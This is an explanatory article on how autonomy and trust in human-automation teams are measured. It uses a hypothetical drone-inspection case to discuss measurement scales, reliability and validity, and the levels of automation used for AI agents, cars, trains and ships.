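# Measuring Autonomy and Trust in Autonomy: Scales for Human-Automation Teams

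## Why autonomy and trust need scales, and what a scale is

Automated systems help to fly aircraft, steer cars and ships, drive trains, guide weapons and do office work on computers, usually with a person in charge. The authorities that certify these systems and the organisations that run them need to measure how much the machine does without the person and how far the person trusts it. Engineers and psychologists have proposed many ways to measure both, but no agreed scale exists for either.

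A hypothetical company inspects power lines with drones, each with its own operator, and asks the aviation authority to let one operator supervise five. Each drone follows a planned route, steers round trees, photographs the insulators and marks any that look cracked. If it loses its position fix or meets an obstacle it cannot get past, it hovers and alerts the operator. In its application, the company describes the drones as having "level 4 autonomy" and reports that operators in its trials gave them an average trust score of 4.2 out of 5.

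To decide, the authority needs to know how much the drones do alone and whether the operator will rely on them only where they perform well. An operator who rechecks every photograph from five drones will fall behind, while one who rechecks none will miss the cracks that the software misses. The two numbers are less helpful than they seem, because "Level 4" may describe the flying but not the judging of cracks, and the 4.2 may come from operators who liked drones that were often wrong.

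### Automation, autonomy and the team

Automation is a machine doing all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Autonomy is harder to define. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) concedes that discussing autonomy without arguing about its definition is "likely impossible". *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (Ballin, 2016), a plan for NASA's aeronautics research, gives a workable definition of autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control.

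The same plan distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows a script, perhaps a very sophisticated one, and stops and waits for a person when something happens that the script does not cover. An autonomous system decides on the spot what to do, though someone else still sets its goals and its way of deciding may be simple. By this criterion, the inspection drone is autonomous when it finds a way round a tree, but only automated when it meets a crane and hovers. Because the same drone can be both within a single flight, a single figure for its autonomy is suspect.

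Other definitions include permission. AIAA defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that achieves its goals within delegated, bounded authority. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise starts from a machine to which someone has delegated a task. Both documents distinguish autonomy from artificial intelligence, which is one means of achieving it. A drone that runs on hand-written rules can be autonomous, and a sophisticated program that only advises a pilot need not be.

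*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, an entity's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Neither implies the other. In the paper's example, the early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. NASA never fully used their capabilities for acting alone because a failure would have been too expensive, so a large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth. The opposite mismatch, more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, is the dangerous one. In the drone case, the authority would decide how self-directed the drones are, and it wants evidence beforehand of how self-sufficient they are.

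Self-sufficiency also depends on the surroundings. As Bradshaw and colleagues point out, a household thermostat does its small job well without supervision, but it wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. They conclude that autonomy is a property of the interaction between machine, task and situation, and that it makes little sense to treat it as a component engineers can install. If they are right, readers can interpret any figure in the company's application only if they know the weather, terrain and type of line involved when the company obtained it.

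A human-automation team consists of one or more people and automated systems working on a shared task. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) argues that putting an operator beside an autonomous agent is not enough to make a team, because a team emerges from a three-way relation between the person, the agent and the work situation. According to AIAA, the person has to know what the agent is doing, why it did what it did, and what it will do next. An operator with five drones might know all this on a quiet morning but lose track when a gust front sends three of them into a hover at once, even though the operator and the drones are the same.

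Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trustworthiness is how much the system can actually be relied on for a given task in given conditions.

### What a scale permits

People have long disagreed about whether attitudes and feelings can be measured. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation is measurable, and its 19 members finished as divided as they had started. One member argued that a numerical law about sensation is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add two sensations together. The committee had used a loudness scale developed by Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, as its test case. To resolve the dispute, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement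 in the broadest sense as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then distinguished four types of scale by how far the numerals can be changed without losing the information they record.

The numbers on a *nominal* scale are only names. A football team could swap its players' shirt numbers without losing anything, and averaging them would be meaningless. An *ordinal* scale records only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes, equal steps on it have no physical meaning. The gap between 3 and 4 need not match the gap between 8 and 9.

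An *interval* scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length, weight, duration and counts are measured on ratio scales.

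| Scale | Change to the numbers that loses nothing | Summaries that remain meaningful | Example from the drone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-for-one swap of labels | Counts, the most common class | Code for the cause of an alert |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | "Level 4"; one trust rating from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant | Mean, standard deviation | Clock time of an alert |
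| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | All of the above, and ratios | Minutes between alerts |

Treating ranks as quantities can mislead. Suppose the company tries two control screens, and five operators rate their trust in the drones from 1 to 5 with each. With screen A they answer 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, and with screen B they all answer 3. The averages are 3.2 and 3.0, so operators appear to trust the drones more with A. But the ratings are ordinal, so any numbers in the same order would serve as well. If the five possible answers were numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 instead, A would average 3.6 and B 4.0, reversing the result although no operator changed an answer. B has the higher median under both numberings.

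Stevens tolerated averages of ranks. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them often led to fruitful results, though the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Several physicists found him too lenient and refused to call ranking measurement at all, because order alone gives too little structure to justify numbers. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson found him too strict. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), they objected that software designers were using the four types as a guide while ignoring decades of work in data analysis. The scheme is probably best used as a warning. When a harmless relabelling reverses a conclusion, as it does with the two screens, nobody should grant a permission based on that conclusion.

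Levels of autonomy may not be ordinal. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness, which makes it unclear whether it ranks above or below a machine with the reverse profile.

### Reliability and validity

Engineers usually use "reliability" to mean how seldom a machine fails. In measurement theory, the word describes the measuring instrument. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) explains it as the extent to which observed scores are consistent over replications of a measurement procedure. The US National Academies describe the common forms of replication: the same test on different occasions, parallel versions of a test, similar questions within one test, and different judges scoring the same performance. When judges assign the scores, AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the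 American testing standards, treats variation between qualified judges as error.

If two inspectors read the same drone manual and one rates the drone's autonomy at level 3 while the other rates it at level 4, their disagreement shows that the scale can be applied in different ways, and may show nothing about the drone. Repeated measurements of trust need more careful interpretation. If an operator rates their trust at 4 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, the questionnaire may be unstable, or the operator may trust the drones less because one hit a pylon on Wednesday, which is a change the questionnaire should detect.

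Reliability is not enough, because a scale can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning. A scale also needs validity, which concerns what its numbers mean. Two kinds of validity matter most for autonomy and trust, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of both. To assess predictive validity, the simpler of the two, an investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome of interest independently, and computes the correlation between them. For example, an employer who does not care whether applicants can manipulate wooden blocks will still use a block test if it predicts performance at work.

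Construct validity is evidence that an instrument measures what it is named after. Researchers need it when there is no accepted measure to check the instrument against. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also have reason to be distressed by failing. So the investigator collects more facts. The scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, though such correlations would be expected if the test measured ambition. No single result is decisive, but the anxiety interpretation becomes more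 credible because it accounts for the whole pattern, including the missing correlations.

The same is true of a trust questionnaire. The company's score of 4.2 might reflect trust, a liking for new technology, or loyalty to an employer who wants the permission. To tell these apart, someone would have to show that the score falls after the drones make errors, that it correlates with how often operators recheck the photographs, and that it does not simply reflect a liking for new technology.

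A scale can be developed even without an established measure to check it against. People first judged temperature by touch. They accepted the thermometer partly because its readings roughly agreed with touch, and it then proved so much more regular that it replaced touch. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. Measures of trust and autonomy could develop the same way, though a physical theory of heat also explained why the thermometer worked, and trust has no comparable theory.

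Later testing standards narrowed what can be claimed about a test's validity. AERA's *Validity*, another chapter of the same standards, applies the term to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in suitable courses does not justify using it to evaluate their teachers. Whoever proposes the new use must supply evidence for it. Similarly, a questionnaire that researchers validated for comparing two screens in a laboratory cannot yet support a decision about how many drones one person may supervise.

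### Three tests for every measure

These ideas reduce to three questions that one can put to any measure of autonomy or trust.

*Do different raters get the same result?* Agreement alone establishes little, because raters would also agree on the drones' serial numbers, which measure nothing. But a measure that fails this test cannot support a rule, because an applicant's result would depend on which inspector reviewed the file.

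Another test of a measure is whether it predicts outcomes that matter, which for the authority are missed cracks, collisions, and the time an operator takes to deal with a hovering drone. A chief pilot's hunch about which operators will cope might pass this test but fail on agreement if another chief pilot has a different hunch.

AIAA defines certification as a determination by the proper authority that a system complies with the applicable criteria, so a usable measure has to support a yes-or-no decision. Its scale must allow the arithmetic that the decision requires. A rule that five drones together may send no more alerts per hour than one drone does today needs counts, because levels can't be added. The evidence must also come from the use in question, and the measure must remain valid when people try to meet a target based on it. The Department of Defense cites Goodhart's law, which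 says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the authority capped alerts per hour, the company could meet the cap by reprogramming the drones to continue in situations where they used to stop.

The Department prefers policies that specify outcomes, decisions and processes to policies that fix a metric. Its directive on autonomy in weapons requires senior officials to review systems based on what they do, namely select and engage targets without further human intervention, and sets no numerical threshold. It dates from 2012 and needed only minor changes in 2023. The rule has worked well for identifying the systems that need close review, but reviewers still need a way to tell whether a given system is good enough.

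Few measures pass all three tests, and the agencies that need them have said so. Under NASA's August 2016 plan, a small number of operators would manage teams of uncrewed aircraft over large areas by 2025, a larger version of the five-drone case. In companion slides on the research this would require, Ballin called for metrics of trust, performance and human interaction, and for metrics to infer when an intelligent system can be relied on for a safety-critical function. He listed "User's trust in the system" beside resilience and stability among the properties to measure. He also included certification standards for human-machine teams among the research needs.

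Nine years later, in September 2025, the Department of Defense described its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The Department works on different aircraft under different rules, so this does not prove that NASA's programme fell short. The Department says that evaluating a team takes more than questionnaires about users' impressions, and that current metrics depend on single-use test cases and do not show how to measure the effectiveness of people and machines working as partners. It adds that reaction time and accuracy, the traditional measures of human performance, may miss much of what happens in a complex operation. It tells its testers to use established metrics where they exist, such as those for situational awareness, which is how well team members perceive and understand what is going on and anticipate what comes next. But it warns that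 validating such metrics, and those for trust, will take significant investment and specialised staff.

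## Levels of automation: ranking who decides and who acts

The "level 4" in the drone company's application is a level of automation, the oldest kind of autonomy measure. Each level is a rank on an ordered list of ways to divide a task between a person and a machine. Engineers have written many such lists, so the rank means little until the company says which one it used. Depending on the list, a level 4 machine might propose an action, share the work of carrying one out, or do almost everything by itself.

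### Ten levels for an undersea arm

The best-known list of automation levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which addressed a practical problem. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance. Undersea work was reaching depths that endangered divers' lives, but remote arms were clumsy and cameras failed in murky water. A vehicle without a cable could exchange signals with its ship only by sound, which takes more than a second to travel two kilometres. No robot could do the whole job alone, so engineers looked for arrangements in which a computer did short stretches of the work while a person planned, watched and stepped in.

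One prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Sheridan worked, could unscrew a nut. The operator entered a series of commands to grip the nut, rotate it half a turn and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go, turned back and repeated the cycle.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, in paraphrase, run as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
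|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision the person has already made | Finds the options, selects one, hands it over |
| 2 | Lists the options | Selects and starts |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | May select a different one; starts |
| 4 | Selects one action | Does it or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it, and acts unless stopped | Can veto in time |
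| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports | Learns afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Nothing |

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, trace the list to a few steps: someone gets the options, selects one, approves it, starts the action and tells the other party about it. The computer takes over more of these steps further down the table. At level 2 it finds the options, which gives it some influence, since an operator who sees three ways to free a jammed nut may not think of a fourth. At level 3 the operator can still choose something other than the computer's suggestion, but at level 4 the operator can only accept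 or reject a single proposal.

At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves. At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action, so it goes ahead even if the operator has fallen asleep. From level 7 the operator has no say beforehand, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards.

A veto is useful only if the operator notices the planned action in time to stop it. Suppose each of the five drones silently shows its next manoeuvre on its own screen for 10 seconds before flying it, and the operator looks at each screen in turn for 8 seconds. The operator then looks at each screen once every 40 seconds. A 10-second window that opens at a random moment has an 18 in 40 chance, or 45%, of overlapping with that look, so the operator misses the other 55% of manoeuvres. Although the design is at level 6, the operator is working at level 7 or higher for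 most manoeuvres.

The list also ranks systems mostly by who decides rather than by how much the machine does. The nut-turning arm ran a loop, measured forces and chose between two branches without help, but it arguably still belongs at level 1 because the operator had made every decision in advance.

### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this by dividing what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a machine's profile consists of four levels. The nut-turning arm scores low on deciding and high on acting.

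A collision-warning system in a car has nearly the opposite profile. Its radar measures the distance and speed of the car ahead many times a second without the driver's involvement. Its software then divides the gap by the closing speed. If the gap is 30 metres and shrinking by 15 metres a second, impact is 2 seconds away, and a buzzer sounds. The buzzer is one suggestion, to brake, which the driver can ignore, and the system never applies the brakes itself.

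Suppose a rater gives the warning system 8 for acquiring information, 8 for analysing it, 3 for deciding and 1 for acting. The average is 5. On the original list, level 5 is a machine that selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, but the warning system cannot carry out any action. A train stop is an old railway device with an arm beside the track that rises when the signal is red and trips the brakes of any train that passes. It registers a single fact, does no analysis and acts without human approval. A rater might give it 2, 1, 7 and 10, which also averages 5. The warning system fails to prevent a crash when the driver does not react, while a faulty train stop can halt a train that was cleared to proceed. An authority that saw only the averages would have no reason to ask different questions about the two systems.

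Profiles are also hard to rate. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their ranks for deciding and acting, so raters have to improvise for the first two stages, where it is unclear what approving or vetoing a radar reading, for example, would mean. The stage a task belongs to can also depend on how people use the output. Software that marks an insulator as cracked is doing analysis if an engineer checks the photograph, but it is making the decision if the repair crew replaces every marked insulator without checking.

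Parasuraman and colleagues also printed a revised version of the ten levels. A computer that suggests one option is at level 3 in the 1978 list but at level 4 in the revised list, where level 3 is a computer that narrows the choice to a few. Two careful inspectors could therefore rate the same machine differently only because they learned the scale from different papers.

### Endsley and Kaber's list

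Ballin's plan for NASA presents the four stages alongside a different ten-level list, by Endsley and Kaber. Endsley and Kaber designed theirs to suit piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and teleoperation. It covers four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each level assigns every function to the human (H), the computer (C) or both (H/C).

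| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2. Action support | H/C | H | H | H/C |
| 3. Batch processing | H/C | H | H | C |
| 4. Shared control | H/C | H/C | H | H/C |
| 5. Decision support | H/C | H/C | H | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | H/C | H/C | H/C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | H/C | C | H | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | H/C | H/C | C | C |
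| 9. Supervisory control | H/C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

An autopilot that holds the heading the pilot sets is an example of batch processing. In a rigid system, the computer generates the options and the person must choose among them.

The order of this list is partly a matter of choice. One level clearly outranks another if the computer does at least as much in every function and more in at least one. Three neighbouring pairs don't meet this standard. From level 3 to 4, the computer gains a share in generating options but does less of the implementing. From 6 to 7, it takes over generating but loses its share in selecting. From 7 to 8, it takes over selecting but does less of the generating.

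Adding up points for each function doesn't settle the order either. With 0 points for H, 1 for H/C and 2 for C, levels 3 and 4 tie at 3 points, and levels 6 and 7 tie at 5. Level 8 scores 6 points and level 7 scores 5, but if generating options counts three times as much as the other functions, level 7 scores 9 and level 8 scores 8. At level 7 the machine generates the options, while at level 8 it helps generate them and then selects one. Which level is more automated depends on whether generating or selecting options matters more in the task.

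### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons and AI often use a simpler division. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act without their approval, on the loop when it acts unless they stop it, and out of the loop when it acts without giving them a chance to stop it. These correspond roughly to levels 1 to 5, level 6, and levels 7 to 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a similar scheme that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. Its five modes are no automation, decision support, deciding and acting with the human's consent, deciding and acting while the human can only veto, and full automation. The last three closely match in, on and out of the loop.

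Three categories are easy to apply, and two raters will probably agree more often on three than on ten. But lawyers and human-factors researchers can use the terms differently. A lawyer would consider an operator who approves every step to be in the loop, while Kaber and Endsley consider anyone removed from direct, real-time control to be out of it, including a supervisor who accepts or rejects the computer's actions.

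One of their examples shows how much the two meanings can differ. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and only one person on board survived. The crew had relied on an automatic warning that failed, and had not checked the settings themselves. No machine acted without their approval, so they were in the loop by the three-way division. But they did not know the state of their aircraft, so they were out of the loop in Kaber and Endsley's sense. The three-way division describes a person's authority, and someone can have full authority without the knowledge to use it.

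### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents have led researchers to write lists of automation levels again. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent as software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as a computer it shares with its user. They define five levels by the user's role. To compare the levels, they imagine one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it to help find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

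At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. In the example, the user gives the reading to the agent and does the data analysis, but can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

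At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*. The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further, and the user can comment, pause it or request changes. The user cannot freely edit the agent's output and may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential action. The agent picks the report's format itself and asks the user to confirm it. At level 5 the agent delivers a finished report, and the user is an *observer* with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

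These roles describe what the design permits, and real users may not fill them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues, which found that some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A low level also doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues treat whoever issues the request as the user, and that may be another AI agent, so a level 1 agent could have a program as its operator.

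### Can a weak agent be at the top level?

Feng and colleagues also claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". In their example, the model, tools and computer stay the same while the level rises from 1 to 5. A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action.

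The reverse case is a harder test of Feng and colleagues' definition, which lets a developer put a weak agent at level 5 by removing every control except the off-switch. They accept this for simple, well-defined tasks. But given the economics question, the same agent might invent references and base its conclusions on them, and the user could only watch or switch it off.

In one respect, level 5 is even the easiest level for a weak agent, because the agent never has to judge when to ask. At level 4 it has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval, and at level 3 it has to judge when advice would help. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions for designers.

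Their proposed measure of autonomy depends instead on how much help an agent needs to pass a test. Testers set a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the mark, it is at level 5. If not, they let a user give approvals, then advice, and so on down the roles. The first role that gets it to the pass mark determines its level. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an agent scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. It is at level 3, whatever level its developer intended. A weak agent can reach level 5 only if the tasks are easy.

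The test works well for a strong agent that has to wait for approval. The agent stalls in the first round and passes in the second, so the testers put it at level 4, as its developer intended. A weak agent whose only control is an off-switch finishes the first round and fails. Further rounds can't help because it has no way to receive advice. The testers must either leave it without a level or add controls that the real product lacks. If they add controls, they end up giving a low rating to an agent that takes no instructions in actual use.

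Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency explains the conflict. The definition describes self-directedness, or how free the agent is, which a developer can set at will. The test measures self-sufficiency, or how little help the agent needs, which depends on its capability and on the tasks. Feng and colleagues' claim is therefore right about self-directedness but wrong about self-sufficiency. Bradshaw and colleagues considered it dangerous for a machine to have more freedom than competence. That mismatch is visible only when someone records both properties, so a single "level 5" on an autonomy certificate would hide it.

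### Arithmetic with levels

All these lists are ordinal at best, so treating the ranks as quantities can give contradictory results. Suppose one fleet has three drones that act only with approval and two that are fully automatic, while another has five drones that act unless the operator vetoes. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, approval is level 5, veto is 6 and full automation is 10, so the first fleet averages 7 and the second 6. On Endsley and Kiris's list, numbered from 1 to 5, the corresponding levels are 3, 4 and 5, so the first fleet averages 3.8 and the second 4. Which fleet appears more autonomous therefore depends on the list used.

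The ranks also can't show that one drone is "twice as autonomous" as another. On the ten-level list, a fully automatic drone ranks 10 and one that needs approval ranks 5, so the first has twice the rank of the second. On the five-mode list, the same drones rank 5 and 3, and the ratio falls to one and two-thirds. Because the ratio depends on which list is used, it doesn't describe the drones themselves.

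Setting a limit, on the other hand, only requires the levels to be in order. The aviation authority could rule that no drone may operate above level 5 on the 1978 list when deciding to leave its planned route, meaning that the operator has to approve every deviation. Two inspectors could check the drone's software against that rule without adding or averaging levels, because the rule specifies the list and the decision it applies to.

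## Levels written into standards and rules

Regulators of cars, trains, ships and aircraft already attach duties to levels, or have tried to. A level can determine who has to watch the road, who has to be aboard, or how much evidence a manufacturer must give the regulator. The four sectors use similar numbers to rank different things.

### Cars: who drives and who takes over

Most people who talk about the "levels" of a self-driving car mean the six in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE, an engineers' association, wrote the current version jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The levels depend on who performs the driving task, meaning steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events, but not choosing a destination.

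They also depend on who handles the *fallback*, the response when the system can't keep driving because something has failed or the car is leaving the conditions it was built for. A person can take over the driving, while a system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. The conditions a feature was built for, such as road type, weather, speed and lighting, are called its operational design domain.

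| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No limits |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | User, when needed | Limited |
| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
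| 5. Full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, even if the car does all the steering and braking. At Level 3 they can stop supervising but must take over when the car signals them to, and react to an obvious fault such as broken suspension. At Level 4 they are a passenger and may sleep.

A Level 3 feature need not drive better than a Level 2 feature. The standard's example of a Level 3 feature drives only in slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic, while a Level 2 feature may steer and brake on motorways, country roads and city streets, though its driver has to catch whatever it misses. A manufacturer could in principle turn that Level 2 feature into a Level 3 feature without improving its steering or vision, by confining it to traffic where it almost never errs and telling drivers they may look away.

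To reach Level 3, the manufacturer would also have to make the feature detect when it is about to leave its domain or has failed, and request help early enough for a person to respond. Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, a car whose driver ignores the request normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts an emergency stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time and must keep driving safely throughout.

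A Level 3 car that stops itself when the driver doesn't respond looks a lot like a Level 4 car. SAE International separates them by whether the feature can always reach a minimal risk condition without the driver. A feature that can do so where there is a clear shoulder but needs the driver where there isn't is Level 3, and SAE International does not allow it to be called "partial Level 4" or 3.5. Stopping in the lane because the driver has not responded counts as damage limitation and does not raise the feature's level. The boundary evidently caused trouble in practice, since SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer wording on Levels 3 and 4 first among that year's changes.

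Level 4 can also be easier to achieve than Level 3. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The standard acknowledges that the division of roles and the operating conditions are independent, but combines them into one list for simplicity. Under the standard, a description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 should therefore give its operational design domain along with its level.

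A car has no single level; its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking. Automatic emergency braking doesn't affect the level, because it intervenes only for a moment. A car that can brake without the driver's consent may therefore be at Level 0, although on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list an action taken without approval ranks at 6 or higher.

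### Levels that nobody can measure

According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level to reflect what it designed the feature to do and what it tells users to do. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still at Level 3 and the user is still supposed to take over. A prototype that its manufacturer intends for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

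Two inspectors who read the manufacturer's documents should therefore agree on the level, which most scales in this field don't make possible. The level reflects what the manufacturer intends the car to do, so the inspectors would need other evidence to know whether the car can do it.

This becomes a problem when a law attaches duties to the level. California's testing rules for autonomous vehicles cover Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. In 2020 Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2, which put it outside those rules. Since 2021, the US federal road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes. Its order, which it amended in 2025, requires more reporting for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2. In both cases, a company's description of its own product affects which requirements it must meet.

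British law gives drivers one threshold to remember instead of numbered levels. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government, rather than the manufacturer, authorises a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but has to take over when the car issues a proper request.

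Others have proposed new categories. In 2023 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, suggested describing cars by what the person has to do: eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, eyes on and hands off, eyes and hands off, or no driver. Buyers would easily understand these categories, but "eyes and hands off" covers both features whose driver must be ready to take over and features whose driver may sleep, a distinction SAE and ISO worked to clarify. In a 2020 paper that the standard lists as a reference, Shi, Gasser and colleagues sort functions by whether they warn, drive continuously or step in during an emergency. Their scheme has a place for automatic braking, which SAE's lacks.

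SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", so they are not grades. Level 4 is not better than Level 2, and a feature is not unsafe just because it fails to meet the definition of Level 4. The definitions support this view, though readers are likely to rank six categories numbered from 0 to 5. The levels do have an order in another respect, since the system takes over more of the task at each step from Level 0 to Level 4. California's rule works either way because it only has to list the levels it covers.

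### Trains: which jobs the staff still do

Urban railways use grades of automation, which the International Electrotechnical Commission defines in its standards. At grade 0 a driver runs the train by sight, as on a street tram. At grade 1 the driver still accelerates and brakes, while the signalling keeps trains apart and can stop one that goes too fast. At grade 2 the train drives itself from one station to the next, but a driver in the cab closes the doors, starts the train and watches the track. Many metro lines work this way, including London's Victoria line.

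At grade 3, an attendant on the train looks after the doors and deals with emergencies, but nobody watches the track from a cab. London's Docklands Light Railway works this way. At grade 4, the train needs no staff aboard, and the system or the control room handles emergencies, as on Copenhagen's metro.

The standards list the jobs involved in running a train and state for each grade whether staff or the system performs them. As the grade rises, jobs move only from staff to the system, so the order of the grades doesn't depend on how anyone weighs the jobs. Endsley and Kaber's list lacks this property, as its levels 7 and 8 show.

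Automation is much easier to grade on a track than on a road. Rails steer the train, the signalling system controls which trains may enter each stretch, and fences or platform doors keep people out. The Commission's safety standard for driverless urban trains is written for an exclusive guideway, so the operating conditions are largely fixed before a train is graded, whereas a car's level leaves most of them unspecified.

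The grade becomes less informative on an open main line. The mining company Rio Tinto runs ore trains across the Western Australian desert with no staff aboard, as on the Copenhagen metro. But the ore trains pass over level crossings, so an authority would have to ask how they deal with a lorry stuck on the rails, a question that barely arises in a metro tunnel.

### Ships: where the crew are

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) recounts. For that review it distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

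- Degree one: seafarers are aboard and in control, with some automated processes and decision support.
- Degree two: people elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers aboard.
- Degree three: people elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers aboard.
- Degree four: the ship's own operating system makes decisions and determines actions.

The first three degrees depend on where people are. A ship moves from degree two to degree three when its crew go ashore, even if its software stays the same. A remotely steered hull with little software could be degree three, while a crewed ship whose computer plans and carries out most manoeuvres might be only degree one. Degree four depends on who makes the decisions, and its definition does not mention the crew.

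Researchers can easily confuse remote control with autonomy. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak, van Rooy and Saroukanoff, 2026) describes the top level as a fully remote vessel with no human intervention. On the IMO's scale, a remotely controlled ship belongs at degree two or three, because someone ashore is intervening all the time.

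In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, published in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The Code's 44 defined terms do not include the four degrees. The applicant instead describes the ship's "modes of operation" by stating which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs each one, who supervises it, and where those people or programs are located. The mode can change between phases of a voyage, so a ship might leave harbour under its crew's control and cross open water autonomously.

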